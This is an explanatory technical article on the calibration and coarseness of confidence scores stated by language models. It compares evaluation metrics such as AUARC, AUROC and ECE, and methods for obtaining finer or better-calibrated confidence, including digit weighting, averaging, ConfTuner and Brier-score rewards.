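On SST-2, the model stated only eight different percentages, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. If a company leaves the least confident 23.6% of labels to people, the model's remaining labels are 97.9% accurate. To reach at least 98%, the company has to leave 39.7% to people, which raises accuracy to 98.7%, because no confidence threshold gives a share between 23.6% and 39.7%.

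The extra 140 rejected answers all have the same stated confidence. The published accuracies imply that only about 7 of them are wrong, so the company would send about 19 correct labels to people for every error it caught.

The 98% target makes the example look unusually bad. One fewer error among the roughly 660 accepted answers would have raised accuracy at the first threshold above 98%, which could easily have happened with a different sample of reviews. But any target above 97.9% and up to 98.7% falls in the same gap between the thresholds.

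### Straight lines and steps

The company's options form an accuracy–rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share rejected. Researchers summarize the curve by the area under it (AUARC), where higher is better. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy where every answer is rejected.

With coarse scores, the curve has only a few points, and the area depends on how the evaluator joins them. A straight line between two points implies that accuracy rises gradually as the company rejects more answers, which would require thresholds that do not exist. Steps keep accuracy at its previous level until the next real threshold. Merdjanovska and colleagues computed both areas for Qwen3-32B and averaged them over the four datasets:

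| Confidence score | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps | Answers on the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated percentage | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated percentage for the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Mean of four stated percentages | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Token score | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

With steps, sampling agreement falls from first place to last and is only slightly better than random confidence, which has an AUARC of 0.652. The token score doesn't change because it has almost no ties. Agreement also falls from first to last for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 0.814 to 0.703, although that comparison has no token scores because the interface did not provide them.

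The two calibrated models from the start of this section show where the inflation comes from. A third way to fill the gaps is to reject tied answers at random, which a company could actually do:

| Method | Always states 0.80 | States 0.60 or 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Random choice among ties | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Steps | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The model with one stated value gains the most area from straight lines, although its scores are useless for choosing which answers to reject. Its line rises from 80% accuracy to the 100% assigned by convention when every answer is rejected, but rejecting answers at random would leave its accuracy at 80% throughout. Straight lines probably inflated the area for sampling agreement too. If all four samples agreed on 90% of the questions and 72% of those answers were correct, the last segment alone would add 0.126 to the area, about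 as much as the reported difference of 0.125.

Steps are the safer choice for coarse scores, and Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend them as the standard, but steps make a model look slightly worse than it is. For the model with two confidence values, choosing at random among the answers scored 0.60 gives 0.94, which is much closer to the straight-line figure than to the step figure.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the public code of several earlier studies joins points with straight lines. They attribute this partly to the use of a general area function in scikit-learn, which has no dedicated function for AUARC. They also describe steps as the default for AUROC, but Jiménez‐Valverde and *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* both describe ROC analysis as using straight lines. Straight lines are valid on a ROC curve because choosing randomly among ties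 can achieve any point on them on average. Precision–recall curves need a third rule for joining points, and *Precrec*, which describes software for drawing these curves, notes that ties can leave neighbouring points far apart even in large datasets.

More distinct values did not always mean more information. Despite their ties, the stated percentages had a higher AUROC than the token scores (0.661 compared with 0.623). When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 100, the share of answers that used the five most common values rose from 92% to 99%, but the AUARC with steps barely changed, from 0.713 to 0.716.

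Their ECE figures are less dependable. They report an average ECE of 0.223 for confidence drawn at random between 0 and 1, lower than the 0.235 for Qwen3-32B's stated percentages. But with ten or more bins, evenly spread random scores must have an ECE of about 0.25 or more, whatever the model's accuracy, so the calculation must have differed from the usual one.

### What rounding costs human forecasters

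To measure directly what rounding costs, an evaluator needs the finer forecast for comparison, and a language model normally prints only the round number. Records of human forecasts make the comparison possible. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They divided the probability scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier score. The table shows the average percentage increase across questions, so larger numbers mean a greater loss of accuracy:

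| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost far more accuracy than the others when their forecasts were rounded into bins, which suggests that their fine distinctions carried information. The average superforecaster needed about 11 bins before the loss was too small to detect statistically.

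The largest percentage increases exaggerate the effect, because superforecasters had very low Brier scores on some questions, where even a small absolute increase is a large percentage. Their median increases were 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%. Rounding to midpoints also adds miscalibration. With two bins, a forecaster who forecasts only 0 or 1 and is always right would go from a Brier score of 0 to 0.0625, because the forecasts would become 0.25 and 0.75. The resolution would be unchanged, and recalibration could remove the entire increase. Friedman and colleagues report that their findings also held when they rounded to the average forecast in each bin.

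With that kind of rounding, the Brier score changes by twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within bins, minus the variance of the forecasts within bins. These are the two extra terms that Stephenson and colleagues identified. Rounding makes the score worse if the finer differences between forecasts follow the outcomes closely enough, and improves it if those differences are mostly noise.

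In the human data, rounding forecasts to seven bins made some scores worse and others better. Superforecasters lost most on forecasts near 0 or 1, where their Brier scores worsened by 85.8% on average, compared with 1.8% near 0.5. Among all forecasters, the median change near 0 or 1 was a 0.5% improvement, perhaps because rounding moved overconfident forecasts towards the middle.

Forecasters also round their own probabilities. About 74% of the forecasts in the tournament were already multiples of 0.05, so the study measures the loss from further rounding, not the full loss from using round numbers.

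Language models mostly state confidence near the top of the scale, where superforecasters and ordinary forecasters differed most. If a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 95, the loss from that shared score could be negligible or severe, depending on whether the finer probabilities behind those answers track correctness as closely as a superforecaster's do.

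## Ways to obtain finer confidence scores, and what they improve

An evaluator can turn a few round confidence values into thousands of distinct ones by adding a small random number to each answer's score. This removes the ties and makes the histogram look smooth, but the new scores contain no more information about which answers are right. Random noise is therefore a useful control for any method of producing finer confidence scores. Such a method is worth using only if it improves calibration, or the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, by more than noise would.

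### What random noise changes

Suppose a model states 0.80 for 1,000 answers and is right 80% of the time. An evaluator then adds a random number between −0.05 and +0.05 to each score. Apart from chance variation in the sample, the results are:

| | Original scores | Scores with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct values | 1 | about 1,000 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.025 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
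| Brier score | 0.1600 | 0.1608 |

Adding noise that only breaks ties leaves AUROC the same on average, because AUROC counts a tie as half, which is also the average result of ordering tied answers at random. Noise large enough to reverse the order of two different stated values would usually lower AUROC.

Adding noise to confidence scores can raise the area under the accuracy–rejection curve (AUARC) when it is computed with steps. For the earlier model that outputs 0.60 or 1.00, breaking ties at random raises the area from 0.90 to 0.94. A higher AUARC is therefore weak evidence that a finer score is more informative.

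### A shorter scale

Dai and Wang tested whether models give more useful confidence scores on a shorter scale. They asked for whole numbers from 0 to a maximum of 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and divided each reply by that maximum. They expected a trade-off, because a long scale gives a model more chances to fall back on round numbers, while a short one can express fewer real differences in confidence.

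| Model | Efficiency, 0–5 | Efficiency, 0–20 | Efficiency, 0–100 | ECE, 0–20 | ECE, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

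Metacognitive efficiency measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It was highest on the scale from 0 to 20 for all six models and for a seventh, Llama 3 8B. The average over the seven models was 0.82 on this scale, 0.77 on the scales ending at 10 and 50, and 0.76 on the scale ending at 100.

GPT-5.2's confidence scores on MMLU were also more varied on the shorter scale, with entropy rising from 1.48 bits on the 100-point scale to 2.85 bits on the 20-point scale. The 1.48 figure is too low, since the published shares of the most common values imply at least 1.9 bits, but entropy still increased. A shorter scale can evidently yield finer scores if the model uses more of its values.

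To calculate metacognitive efficiency, Dai and Wang first choose a cut-off and treat any score above it as high confidence. They then compute

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the share of correct answers with high confidence and F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, H equals F and meta-d′ is 0. Efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′, which in studies of human judgment measures how well a person does the task itself.

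Dai and Wang use cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95, and a score must be strictly above the cut-off to count as high. This admits different replies on different scales:

| Scale | High at a cut-off of 0.9 | High at a cut-off of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

On the ordinary scale, both Llama 4 models most often output 90, which never counts as high confidence. If a model instead outputs 19 out of 20 for some of those answers, they count as high-confidence at the lower cut-off, even if the ranking of its answers is unchanged.

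An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model sorts its answers into the same three groups on both scales, but its replies are slightly higher on the shorter one:

| Reply on 0–100 | Reply on 0–20 | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 20 | 20% | 10% |
| 90 | 19 | 50% | 30% |
| 85 | 18 | 30% | 60% |

The AUROC is 0.655 on both scales because the order is the same. With a cut-off of 0.9, only the top group counts as high on the longer scale, which gives a meta-d′ of 0.44. The top two groups count as high on the shorter scale, which gives 0.78. The real differences are far smaller than this, so a modest shift in the replies could produce them. A shift could also give the shorter scale the lower meta-d′. The published tables do not include the cut-off used for their figures.

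A second weakness is that d′, the denominator of efficiency, can change with the scale even when accuracy does not, because Dai and Wang's formula for d′ also uses the stated confidence. For Llama 4 Scout, meta-d′ rose by only 2% between the longer and the shorter scale (from 1.52 to 1.55), but efficiency rose by 9%. Most of the gain in efficiency must therefore come from a lower d′, although accuracy was almost the same (72.0% and 72.6%).

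The advantage of the shorter scale persisted when Dai and Wang raised the temperature, told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, or reversed the meaning of the endpoints. The advantage was 0.03 for GPT-5.2 in every test and 0.07 for Llama 4 Maverick at all three temperatures. These checks make it less likely that the advantage is an accident of wording, but if they all use the same cut-off, they can't rule out that the cut-off explains it. AUROC would be a better test because it needs no cut-off, but Dai and Wang report it only for the scale that runs to 100.

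The lower ECE does not depend on the cut-off either, and it is the stronger evidence for the shorter scale. However, the ECE advantage on MMLU almost disappears with equal-mass bins. A scale from 0 to 20 takes no extra effort to try, and evaluators can check whether it helps by comparing AUROC and Brier scores on both scales.

### Weighting the digits by their probabilities

When a model prints 95, it discards the probabilities it gave to 90 and 85. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska and colleagues recover part of that information from the digits' token probabilities:

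confidence = Σ 10d × P(first digit = d) + Σ d × P(second digit = d)

Both sums run over the digits from 0 to 9, and the result is a percentage.

The two invented questions that led to a printed 95 show how the formula works. For the first, the model gave probabilities of 0.55 to 95, 0.30 to 90 and 0.15 to 85. The first digit is therefore 9 with probability 0.85 and 8 with probability 0.15, which contributes 88.5. After the model prints the 9, the second digit is 5 with probability 0.55 / 0.85 = 0.65, which adds 3.2, for a total of 91.7.

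For the second question, the probabilities were 0.45 for 95, 0.35 for 90 and 0.20 for 80, and the same calculation gives 90.8. The scores now differ, but by less than they should, since the true means are 92 and 90.25. The error arises because the formula combines the first digit's full distribution with a second-digit distribution that applies only after a 9. An exact calculation would need the second digit's probabilities after every possible first digit, which means running the model again for each one. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept the approximation because the first digit matters most.

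The number 100 is harder to handle because it has three digits. Suppose a model gives 100 a probability of 0.6 and 95 a probability of 0.4. The mean is 98, but the formula would count the initial 1 as 10. The first digit would contribute 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 42 and the second digit, 0, would add nothing, so an almost certain answer would get a score of 42%. Merdjanovska and colleagues don't explain how they treat 100. Their treatment of it may matter little for Qwen3-32B, whose highest stated value on the SST-2 film reviews was 98, but it would matter a lot for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a tokenizer stores each number as a single token, an evaluator can avoid both problems by averaging over whole numbers.

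The table gives Qwen3-32B's averages over four classification tasks for this method and three others. Cost is the number of input and output tokens relative to a request for the label alone.

| Confidence score | Answers on the five most common values | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 92% | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Digits weighted by probability | 1% | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
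| Mean of four stated percentages | 45% | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Stated percentage for the better of two guesses | 93% | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |

Digit weighting produced up to 2,227 distinct values per task, but ECE hardly changed, because a weighted average of overconfident numbers is still overconfident. AUROC rose by 0.009. If 30% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer had the same stated percentage, and all other pairs kept their order, this gain would mean that the weighted scores ordered the tied pairs correctly only about 53% of the time.

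The AUARC with steps improved more, from 0.713 to 0.736. The area for the stated percentages is 0.713 with steps and 0.758 with straight lines, and random tie-breaking should give a figure between the two if accuracy rises with confidence. Some or all of the improvement could therefore come from breaking ties, which is why the noise control matters here.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also point to a practical benefit on SST-2, where weighted digits would let the company in the earlier example reach 98% accuracy while leaving 28.1% of the labels to people instead of 39.7%. Breaking ties at random would do about as well. The 527 labels with higher confidence contain 7 errors, and about 7 of the 140 tied labels are wrong. Accepting 115 of the tied labels at random would add about 6 errors on average, keep accuracy at 98.0%, and leave about 26% of the labels to people.

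The method's main practical attraction is that it lets a company set a threshold at almost any level, but a random number generator would also allow this. The method is still a reasonable choice when token probabilities are available, since it adds no tokens and slightly improves the ranking.

### Averaging several replies

An evaluator without access to token probabilities can ask the model the same question several times and average the stated percentages. At temperature 1, this average estimates the mean of the model's distribution over stated percentages. If every reply is 85, 90 or 95, the average of four replies can take nine values.

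Some of that variety is noise. For the two questions above, the true means differ by 1.75 points, but the difference between two averages of four replies has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the evaluator would often rank the two answers in the wrong order. More replies would reduce the error but take proportionally more compute.

In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, averaging the percentages stated in four replies raised AUROC by 0.017 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.691 to 0.705 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but required four times as much generation as a single stated percentage. ECE rose by 0.003 for both models. Replies can name different labels, in which case a plain average of their percentages mixes confidence in different labels.

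Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, asked models three times for several candidate answers with confidence values and averaged the values, with mixed results. Mean AUROC over five question sets rose from 0.522 to 0.595 for Ministral 8B, but barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B (0.592 to 0.593) and fell slightly for Qwen2.5 7B (0.616 to 0.613). The different prompt also changed the answers, with Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, for example, falling from 87% to 37%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

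### Asking for more than one answer

A prompt can also ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each. Having to name an alternative might lead the model to give its first choice a more realistic probability. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested a version in which the model gave its two best guesses, and they used only its confidence in the preferred one.

This method had the best AUROC and the lowest ECE in the table, although 93% of its scores still fell on five values. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised AUROC from 0.691 to 0.710 and lowered ECE from 0.184 to 0.131, with 95% of scores on five values. Reasoning before answering also improved both measures for both models. The exact ECE figures are doubtful because the same tables give an implausibly low ECE for random scores, but the AUROC gains still show that confidence scores can become more useful without becoming finer.

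With a probability for each candidate answer, rather than a single number, an evaluator can also check that the probabilities add up to no more than 1, as they should when only one answer can be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) apply this check to answers from repeated runs in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They average the confidence for each distinct answer and add up the averages. A total of 1.6 would mean that the model is overconfident in at least one answer, even if the evaluator doesn't know which answer is correct.

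### Why some scoring rules reward honest probabilities

Prompting and averaging leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities by penalizing it based on its stated confidence and whether its answer was right. The penalty has to be a proper scoring rule, which means the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating the true probability.

The Brier score has this property. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states q, the expected penalty is

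p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model outputs 0.70, 0.25 if it outputs 0.90, and 0.30 if it outputs 1.00.

Some plausible penalties don't work this way. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, its expected value in the same example is 0.42 for a stated confidence of 0.70 but only 0.30 for 1.00. Training with this penalty would push the model towards stating 1.00 whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

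The Brier score penalizes rounding much less than overconfidence. Stating the nearest multiple of 0.05 instead of the exact probability adds at most 0.025² ≈ 0.0006 to the expected penalty. Stating 0.95 when the true probability is 0.70 adds 0.25² = 0.0625, a hundred times as much. Training on the Brier score can therefore remove most of a model's overconfidence while leaving its tendency to round largely intact.

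### Training on the probabilities of the numbers

Li and colleagues apply the Brier score to all the numbers a model could print. After the model answers a training question, their method, ConfTuner, takes its probabilities for the confidence numbers from 0 to N, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes

loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/N)²,

where qᵢ is the probability of the number i, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is the average Brier penalty over the numbers the model might print. Training then adjusts the model to lower it.

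Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.667, the best output on a scale up to 100 is 67. A model that reached this optimum would print the same number every time, so digit weighting and averaging would add nothing.

In practice, training may not get that far. The penalty for rounding is small, and a number with a very low initial probability has little influence on the loss, so training raises its probability slowly. A model that almost never prints 67 could settle on 65 or 70 instead.

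They trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several sources, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other question sets. The averages over all five sets were:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

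These AUROC gains are much larger than those from digit weighting or averaging, although the models and tasks differ. Neither random noise nor a general lowering of confidence could produce them. But the benefit was uneven. Qwen's ECE on GSM8K stayed at 0.13, and Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, was still only 0.51. Accuracy also fell in some cases, for example from 71% to 67% for Llama on StrategyQA.

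The improvement did not require a fine scale. Li and colleagues trained Llama on a scale from 0 to 100, but used 0 to 9 for Qwen and Ministral. When they trained Llama on both scales, its HotpotQA results were only slightly better with the longer one (ECE 0.041 against 0.061, AUROC 0.738 against 0.725). Dai and Wang, by contrast, prompted models without this training and found that longer scales were no better than a scale to 20. The difference may arise because training taught the model to use more of the longer scale, but these two results alone can't confirm this.

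### Reinforcement learning with a Brier-type reward

Developers often train models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives a reward for each one. If the reward is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues add a penalty for badly stated confidence:

reward = y − (q − y)²,

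where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence.

If the reward consisted only of the confidence penalty, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The first term removes this incentive by rewarding correct answers. If the model states its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, earns 0.09 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

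Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the deliberately wrong answer would earn a higher reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing relevant paragraphs from some of them to give the model good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. The table compares its results on HotpotQA with those of the same model trained on correctness alone. The table also includes two continuous scores for the answers of the model trained on correctness alone: the average probability of the answer's tokens, and the output of a separate classifier that predicts whether the answer is right.

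| Confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after training on correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Stated, after training with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Average token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The figures in the first row are those of a model that outputs 100% confidence for every answer. Training with the Brier term nearly eliminated this overconfidence but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The token probabilities ranked answers slightly better but were almost as overconfident as the first model's confidence scores. On mathematics problems, the classifier ranked answers better than the Brier-trained model (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), and both had an ECE of 0.10.

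The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. The model's average ECE on six question sets it had not trained on was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone. Prompting contributed much less than the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also subtracts the Brier score from a correctness reward, and uses confidence statements from the reasoning as well as the final one.

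Damani and colleagues also averaged the confidence from several analyses of the same answer. This improved the Brier score only modestly, because repeated analyses usually produced similar numbers. That similarity shows that the model's confidence in a given answer is stable, but not how widely its confidence varies between questions.

The main results for both ConfTuner and the Brier-type reward are error and ranking measures, which don't reflect how many different confidence values a trained model states. For example, a model could state 0.44 for half of the HotpotQA questions and 0.80 for the other half, and answer 44% and 80% of them correctly. It would have an accuracy of 62%, an AUROC of 0.69, a Brier score of 0.20 and an ECE of 0, almost the same as the Brier-trained model's figures. Only a count of the values the Brier-trained model states could therefore show whether its confidence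 had become finer.
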